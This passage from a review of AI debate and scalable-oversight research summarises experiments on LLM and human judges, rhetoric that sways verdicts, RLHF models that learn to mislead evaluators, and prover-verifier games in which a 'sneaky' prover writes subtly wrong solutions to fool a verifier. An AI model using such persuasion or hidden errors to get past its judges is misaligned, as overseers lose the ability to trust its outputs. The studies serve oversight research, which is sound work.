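| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In the first three, the critic was 12 to 20 points better at classifying answers than the judge was when reading only the answer. In the other two, the critic was less than one point better (the smaller Qwen pair) or about six points worse (the gpt-oss pair). Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is the better classifier and the judge checks what the critic tells it.

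They first considered a simpler explanation, that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true of every debater, including the two that did not help their judges. But if a model solves 70% of problems, a critic that approves all its answers is right 70% of the time. Beating the solve rate therefore shows only that the critic does better than blanket approval, not that it knows anything the judge doesn't.

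Another test replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with the 122-billion-parameter model that wrote the debates. The judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to three. With either judge, the debate score was close to the critic's own score of 0.86, which suggests that the critic's ability limited how well the judge could do in debate. Giving the original judge a second consultant with its own solution did not significantly improve the verdicts, so the critic did more than give the judge extra text.

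The size of the gain also depended on the instructions. The original instructions told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer's defence, which made the smaller judge do worse in consultancy. With simpler instructions, debate's lead in the larger Qwen pair fell to seven points. With the stronger judge as well, it fell to two points and was no longer statistically significant.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The three that benefited were also the most capable, and the experiment could have missed gains of three to five points in the other two. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics, where the gpt-oss pair did gain from debate: its judge scored 0.75, against 0.68 in consultancy. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it read only the answer, so the critic only offset the harm done by the proposer's defence. The smaller Qwen judge scored lower after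 a full mathematics debate (0.58) than from the answer alone (0.63).

### Which mistakes the critic prevented

Most judges erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. In 14 of the 20 combinations of judge and format, at least 70% of the errors were of this kind. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, erred both ways. When it read only the answer, it wrongly accepted 11% of all answers and wrongly rejected 14%. In debate, it wrongly accepted 15% and wrongly rejected 8%.

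The puzzles show how a one-sided defence and a critic affect the two kinds of error. The figures below are percentages of all answers.

| What the judge reads | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong answers accepted | Gemini 3 Flash: correct answers rejected | Opus 4.5: wrong answers accepted | Opus 4.5: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 13.3% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Consultancy | 18.3% | 0.8% | 27.7% | 2.5% |
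| Debate | 8.3% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 0.8% |

The proposer's explanation helped the judges recognise correct answers that they could not have worked out themselves. It also made wrong answers more convincing. When a critic was added, the judges accepted a third to a half fewer wrong answers, without rejecting more correct ones.

In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 95% of correct programs in both consultancy and debate, but it accepted about 61% of wrong ones in consultancy and 33% in debate. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and wrong programs was 34 points in consultancy and 62 in debate, so a proposer trained on the debate verdicts would at first get a much clearer signal.

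The critics also made mistakes, mostly by approving wrong answers, which they did for 7% to 20% of all answers. They raised false objections to fewer than 2% of puzzle answers, but to between 3% and 11% of programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false objection is harder to make plausible on a puzzle, where the judge can test it against several worked examples. On a program, the critic can describe a run that never happened. One critic rejected a correct program because the critic had skipped a line that updates a counter when tracing the code. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same faulty run.

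These untrained critics erred in the opposite direction from the one that Wells and colleagues rewarded for winning.

### One critique was enough

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of tasks. Rebuttals had more influence on the weakest judge. They changed 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its error rate barely changed.

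For the larger Qwen pair, a full debate cost about six cents per task, compared with two cents for a single critique. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend using an answer, one independent critique and a verdict when the aim is only to label answers. They don't extend this recommendation to training, where a rebuttal helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### Checking a claim or trusting testimony

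A judge can test a critique against the problem or just decide whom to believe. To find out which the judges did, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | First critique only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
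| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less when they read a critic's opinion. No human has tested the reviewer's reliability, but the drop in checking for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be sampling noise.

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected s only if it was below n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs, produced a table of checks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the minimum is 2n − 1. The judge derived this bound itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program would not reject this case, but the smallest sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 +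 1 = 5, so the judge rejected the program.

In one debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The program printed 4 when the right answer was 1. The critic said it printed 0, but this mistake would not have mattered if the judge had traced through the code. Instead, the judge wrote that the program had a special case for n = 0, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

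The mathematics update complicates this account. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. But the researchers now suspect that the judges mostly adopted the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check it. Much of the judges' apparent checking may have tested nothing that mattered, like the table in the tree example.

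If the critic is the better classifier, a judge that copies it will give better verdicts, so debate can help even if the judge checks nothing. But checking matters once training rewards the critic for winning, because it gives the critic a reason to find real flaws. A judge that trusts the critic's word rewards any objection that sounds authoritative.

### An audit before using debate

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate to label answers on a new kind of task:

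1. Collect a small sample of answers whose correctness is known.
2. Compare the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with the judge's verdicts on the answers alone.
3. Run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

They expect that more rounds will not help if the critic is no better than the judge, or if the judge only paraphrases the critic. They also suggest rewarding critics for testable objections, such as a specific input on which a program fails, and asking the judge to name the check that would best settle the disagreement.

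Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct reference answers. In the researchers' earlier work with BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% after reading the answer alone. The researchers traced much of this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a list of the dates in a range, including both ends. The first to the tenth of January is ten days, but the test required nine dates, so the benchmark counted it as a mistake when the judge accepted a program that returned ten.

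The audit is hardest to carry out where developers most need debate, such as on research plans or experimental designs, because nobody may have a sample of answers known to be correct. Its results also apply only to the players as they were when tested. A critic that passes before training may later learn to win without being right, so developers would have to repeat the audit as training goes on.

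### Whether a critic that may agree is still an opponent

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in the comments that this was not adversarial debate. The researcher argued that if the critic can agree, the set-up resembles a grader with extra scaffolding, and that tests of scalable oversight should include players that try to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had let the critic choose its position so that debate and open consultancy would differ only in whether there was a critic. They plan to train players in both this game and the zero-sum version.

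The proposed training reward depends on whether the players agree. When they disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are both wrong. Suppose the judge decides who is right, and the gain and loss are equal in size. If an answer is correct and the judge would accept it, the critic can agree and get no reward, or object and either gain or lose. A false objection then has a positive expected reward only if the judge would believe it more than half the time.

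In Wells and colleagues' debates, the critic scored no worse for disputing an answer and losing than for agreeing, so it had no reason not to bluff. The new reward would discourage bluffing when the judge is fairly good, but it would do little with a judge like their Llama model, which came to reject most correct answers. The objection therefore still applies to the results so far. They show that a sincere second opinion can help a weak judge, but not what happens when that opinion comes from a player trained to win.

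### How a few fact checks misled the judge

In a small experiment from 2026, letting the judge check a few claims made its verdicts worse. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either the same model or a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, could not see the description.

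The judge could check a limited number of factual claims from the debate with an oracle, another copy of the 70-billion-parameter model that had access to the description. The oracle could reply that the description supported the claim, contradicted it, or did not address it. The table shows how often the judge chose the wrong answer.

| Questions allowed | 70-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge |
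|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that the judge got right without questions but wrong with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began with a faulty reply from the oracle. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered that the text did not address the question. Instead it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

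The smaller judge more often asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the claim, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. This mistake accounted for about 80% of the judge's new errors.

A check can do more harm than good when the judge is already accurate. If a judge is right 98% of the time, checking can correct at most two verdicts in a hundred. If one check in ten is misleading and the judge always follows it, the judge loses about ten correct verdicts in a hundred. The automatic quotation checks in Khan and colleagues' debates avoided much of this problem by covering every quotation from both sides, so a judge could not give one debater extra credit for the only claim it happened to check.

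The larger judge's low error rate without questions also suggests that the dishonest debater was not very persuasive. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each smaller number of questions. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would get all 39 right about one time in eight. Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a request for funding to continue the work, describes the original experiment as small-scale and independent. The follow-up would use larger debaters and best-of-N selection, which could show whether a debater optimised against the judge learns to steer it towards harmless facts.

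### General ability of the judge and the debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of judges by having 13 models argue and judge debates on four sets of questions, including QuALITY. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could not see any source text. Each model received one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. A debater won if the judge picked the wrong answer.

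The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different chatbots. They expected a model below some minimum ability to gain nothing from small improvements, then to improve steadily, and finally to level off once it had mastered the game. For a model with general rating g, the expected rating in the game is

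- E₁ if g is at most g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂ if g is at least g₂

Here α is the slope of the middle part. The data did not always show both flat parts, so the researchers also tried simpler lines. They chose among them with a standard criterion that accepts an extra parameter only if it improves the fit enough.

On three of the four sets, more capable models were better judges, while debater ratings stayed flat. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, judge and debater ratings were both mostly flat. Stronger debaters therefore did not noticeably help or harm the judge. Engels and colleagues consider this normal for an adversarial game. Each result pairs one judge model with one debater model that argues both sides, so a more capable debater strengthens the case for the true answer as well as the false one.

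Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more persuasive debaters raised accuracy on QuALITY. The newer experiment could easily have missed such an effect because it used only 20 questions from each set. If a judge gets 70% of 20 questions right, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Combining many pairs of models reduces the noise in the debates but does not make up for so few questions.

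The finding that the judge's ability matters also seems to conflict with the result for the larger Qwen pair, where a stronger judge made almost no difference to the debate score. The critic's role may explain the conflict. In the Qwen debates, the critic gave its sincere opinion, so even a limited judge could do well by following it. When two debaters argue for assigned answers, the judge has no such opinion to follow and has to weigh the arguments itself.

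Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the chance that a chain of supervision would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 90% chance each give an 81% chance overall. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9% and 14% for their three other games.

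Debate's figure is less encouraging than the comparison suggests, because a judge that guesses is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and the estimate assumes that the lines continue beyond that range without levelling off. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure which answers people like, not just general ability. The researchers only instructed debaters to argue for their side and did not train any model to deceive the judge, so the flat debater ratings do not show that a judge would remain as accurate against debaters trained to exploit it.

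## Human judges under persuasive pressure

Language models did most of the judging in the mathematics and programming experiments, but human judges may have quite different weaknesses. The first evidence that training can exploit human weaknesses came from a set-up with no opponent.

### Training for approval without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. As in open consultancy, the model decided what to defend and nobody argued back.

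Human verdicts were too expensive to use as rewards during training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on verdicts from Khan and colleagues' human judges and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they first watched people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward matched human verdicts almost as closely as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

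People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes with the story. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges' verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
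| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. On the reading task, the trained model's outputs contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions.

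The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, and found that the model received only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of a realistic human evaluation.

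When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, this time giving both models the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

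The original human results still show that people can miss false arguments even with the story in front of them, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human approval produces such arguments. The repeated run suggests that a model learns to persuade mainly when it cannot earn the reward by answering correctly.

### Checking an answer from a trusted model

People can also fail as overseers when the model hasn't been trained to persuade them. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers tried to verify GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The researchers told them the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

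Participants were right 74% of the time without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted them all would have done at least as well. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on questions it got wrong would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

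In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could chat with it answered 69% correctly. Those who also read a very short debate, with one argument for each answer, reached 73%, which was not significantly different from GPT-3.5 alone. The researchers did not test debates with several turns, and they caution that their results are weak evidence about stronger protocols.

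In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people with a chat assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. A reanalysis showed that, on factual questions, participants were most accurate when they did not talk to the assistant at all, and less accurate the longer they talked. This suggests that they relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's. That strategy can raise the combined score without anyone detecting a mistake, but it provides no oversight once the model knows more than the person about every question.

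### Debating against a prior belief

A judge may also have firm opinions about the subject of the debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who doubted those views. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical masks, before and after hearing from GPT-4o.

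Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, and each consultant defended a randomly assigned answer. The models had relevant sources to cite, and judges could question them in both formats. The table shows judge accuracy over 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
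| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptical judges about equally. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among judges with mainstream views because consultancy made them less accurate. When these judges began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer. Among sceptical judges, the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

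The published results for each type of session imply that judges ended up agreeing with about 84% of consultants who defended the truth and 63% of those who defended a falsehood. Judges were too ready to believe consultants in either case. In debate, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% would score 0.25. In both formats, judges were most overconfident when they reported confidence above 80%.

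Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the human participants' demographic details and beliefs. These judges were right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But they agreed with the participants' verdicts in only 66.1% of debates, slightly less than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). A model with a human persona may therefore judge accurately but still predict poorly which arguments would mislead people.

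### People and models judging unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested stronger debaters on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

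Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a claim before and after reading the debate. Each person took part in only one session, so what they learned in one debate could not affect their verdict in another.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. The margin of error for a group that size is about ten points, so the final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4%, also not significantly above chance.

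Judges were more accurate when they were confident. Among people who had read a debate about the claim they were judging, 61.3% chose correctly, but accuracy was 75% among the roughly one in four who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Developers could train debaters on confident verdicts only, but that would reward debaters for making the judge overconfident.

The same debates gave mixed results with language models as judges.

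| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew many of the facts, so they learned little from the debates. Gemma, a much smaller model, may have been too weak to evaluate Opus's arguments.

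The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or false general belief. Among judges given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from their assigned viewpoint and to revise it if they were given strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its viewpoint may have been following the first instruction.

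### Panels of judges

The theoretical case for juries depends on their members making different mistakes. To test this with people, Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts as if groups had voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest of any format with human judges. Both gains were statistically significant.

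Most of the improvement seems to have come from the debate, because individual judges were already right 61.3% of the time after reading one. If three judges with this accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The simple vote was less accurate than that, possibly because judges shared some mistakes. But the percentages appear to come from only 72 groups, so the difference could also be due to chance.

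Discussion did not improve people's accuracy further. Groups that talked for three to ten minutes were 63.0% accurate before the discussion and 62.2% accurate after it. Other participants deliberated with two language models, one arguing for each claim. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

In panels of three and seven language model judges, a bare majority started with one assigned belief and the rest with the opposite belief. No method of voting or deliberation significantly raised accuracy above its level before the debate, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during deliberation.

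Deliberation did help panels of seven judges drawn from several models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Their accuracy had fallen from 61.3% during the debate, so about half of the gain only made up for that drop.

The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation.

| Panel | Minority was right and gave way | Minority was wrong and gave way |
|---|---|---|
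| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, minority judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right had been more confident. Carro and colleagues offer two explanations: the wrong position may have been more persuasive, or the judges instructed to hold a false belief may have held it more firmly. In the varied panels, minority judges gave in more often when they were wrong, but these panels varied the judges' personas as well as their models, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

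A debater that misleads most of a uniform panel may not need to convince everyone, because the misled judges can persuade some of the others during discussion. Having the judges vote independently avoids this problem.

### Rhetoric applied to either side

In the debates by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, neither side had instructions to exploit the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested such instructions in debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers had most often suspected. Each debater made three speeches and had to stick to the facts of the story, which the judges never read.

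For each of four stories, the researchers generated an ordinary debate, then rewrote one side's last two speeches using one of four kinds of rhetoric. They applied each kind to each side in turn and wrote two versions each time, which produced 64 manipulated debates in addition to the 4 originals. After exclusions, there were 369 participants, who each judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit.

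Rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). For example, if people chose the first speaker in 50% of ordinary debates, they would choose that speaker in about 59% of debates where it used the rhetoric and 41% where its opponent did. The four kinds of rhetoric had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant on its own.

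| Rhetoric | What the debater did | Shift | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason | 11.1 points | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | Rearranged earlier information to reinforce first impressions | 9.2 points | 0.105 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points | 0.201 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | 0.201 |

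The verbose debater's extra reason may have been a legitimate one, so that result does not come from length alone.

Liu and colleagues also showed each debate to six language models and kept it only if the rhetoric changed at least one model's verdict in favour of the side using it and changed none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point estimate is therefore for rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and unselected rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But the models used these tactics because the researchers asked them to, and a debater trained to win might find more effective ones.

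The opponent also could not respond to the rhetoric by pointing out a fallacy or explaining the jargon, because its speeches were unchanged from the ordinary debate. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these tactics even when they hear both sides, but it did not test whether a competent opponent could counteract them.

People who notice the rhetoric may be less persuaded by it. After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used it, though only 11% correctly identified the kind of rhetoric. Of those who identified the side, 48% had chosen it, compared with 63% of the other participants. But rejecting an argument may instead have made people more willing to call it biased.

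Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards such evidence, or giving them a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. They have not tested either idea, and the gap in accuracy may exist only because the physical evidence was more decisive in some stories than in others.

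### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. People named the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing.

However, each story was always debated in the same speaking order. The debater accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the culprits in the stories where that debater spoke first may just have been easier to identify. To separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story, researchers would need to run each story in both orders.

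The direction of any order effect is also uncertain. Carro and colleagues had the debaters write simultaneously because their earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker. They also swapped the order of the arguments. The critic in Wells and colleagues' study gained from speaking last, but the final speaker in Liu and colleagues' study could not introduce new evidence, which may have reduced that advantage.

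### Why debate can help people and still reward manipulation

Rahman et al. and Carro et al. measured whether people became more accurate after a debate, while Liu et al. measured how much a debater gains by using rhetoric. The same debate can make people more accurate and also give a debater an advantage for using rhetoric.

Suppose people choose the true side 60% of the time in an ordinary debate, rhetoric adds 8.6 percentage points to the chance of winning for whichever side uses it, and the effects cancel out when both sides use it.

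| Who uses rhetoric | True side wins |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% |
| True side only | 68.6% |
| False side only | 51.4% |
| Both sides | 60% |

Each debater does better with rhetoric whatever its opponent does, so training would push both towards it. If rhetoric helped both sides equally, judge accuracy would end up where it began, and debate would still be better than guessing, but training would have partly rewarded tactics unrelated to the truth. If rhetoric helped the false side five points more than the true side, accuracy would fall to 55%. Liu and colleagues' estimate of 8.6 points combines the gains for both sides, so it does not show which side would gain more.

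None of the 2026 studies trained debaters against human judges over time. They tested fixed models, so they show how people respond to particular arguments, but not how those arguments would change as debaters learned what wins. Arnesen and colleagues' training method required verdicts on about 10,000 transcripts per iteration. At 11 minutes each, the average session length in Rahman and colleagues' study, human judges would need about 1,800 hours per iteration.

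Developers are more likely to train debaters against a model that imitates human judges than against people. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, two simple tests replaced human evaluators during training, and the trained model's incorrect programs then passed tests that people wrote. Liu and colleagues used language models to select rhetoric that later swayed people. Debaters could therefore learn to mislead people even if no person judged them during training.

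## Retraining the judge against its attackers: prover-verifier games

In most experiments so far, the judge stayed fixed while the players learned to persuade it. Arnesen and colleagues retrained their judge but froze it before training the debaters. In a prover-verifier game, the judge keeps learning, and every solution that deceives it becomes an example in its next round of training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues ran such a game at OpenAI (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) and tested whether solutions written for a small model to check were also easier for people to check.

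The proposer (the "prover") writes a solution, and the judge (the "verifier") scores it without input from any other participant, so the setup resembles consultancy more than debate. The proposer is also the attacker, with instructions to deceive the judge on half of its attempts.

### The training loop

Both players were models from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the judge had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training as the proposer. The problems were school mathematics with known answers, half of them reserved for training the judge and half for training the proposer. Each round has three steps:

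1. The judge learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original proposer and the proposers of earlier rounds.
2. The proposer trains against this judge by reinforcement learning. In its helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the judge. In its sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the judge.
3. The new proposer's solutions join the judge's examples for the next round.

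Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the examples carry over.

A solution's reward depends on how far its score is above the average for the same problem and role. Solutions at or below the average receive −1. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions with an average score of 0.5.

| Solution | Judge's score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
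|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct and convincing | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |

This game uses the known answers both to train the judge on which solutions to score higher and to determine whether the proposer is rewarded or penalized for a convincing solution. Debate is meant to work without using known answers in either way. In the Google DeepMind experiments, only the critic trained on true labels had comparable information.

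The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful proposer is always correct and the judge always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the judge rejects every wrong solution that a proposer of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the judge commits to a strategy first and the proposer responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that the proposer can produce any solution, and it does not guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

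### What changed over the rounds

In each round, the sneaky proposer eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful proposer's correct ones, but this took more training steps in later rounds. The two roles shared one set of weights, so interference between them might have caused the slowdown. To test this, the researchers trained separate attackers with three different reward rules and counted the steps each one needed to find an exploit.

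| Judge's computing power relative to the proposer's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak proposers with hard-to-read solutions |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack worked after the first round, within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The judge did not become more robust over the rounds |

The result in the last row is relevant to Wells and colleagues' suggestion that developers use their most capable model as the judge. Kirchner and colleagues suspect it occurred because a proposer can predict the mistakes of a judge very similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings may also explain it.

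The surviving deceptions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the sneaky proposer in round 1 set up the problem correctly but claimed that five times nine is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, arriving at 75. Checking the arithmetic would expose the first error but not the second.

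To test the helpful solutions, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each one and collected 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged the helpful proposer's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, although the proposer solved many more problems. When the researchers instead trained a proposer only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions.

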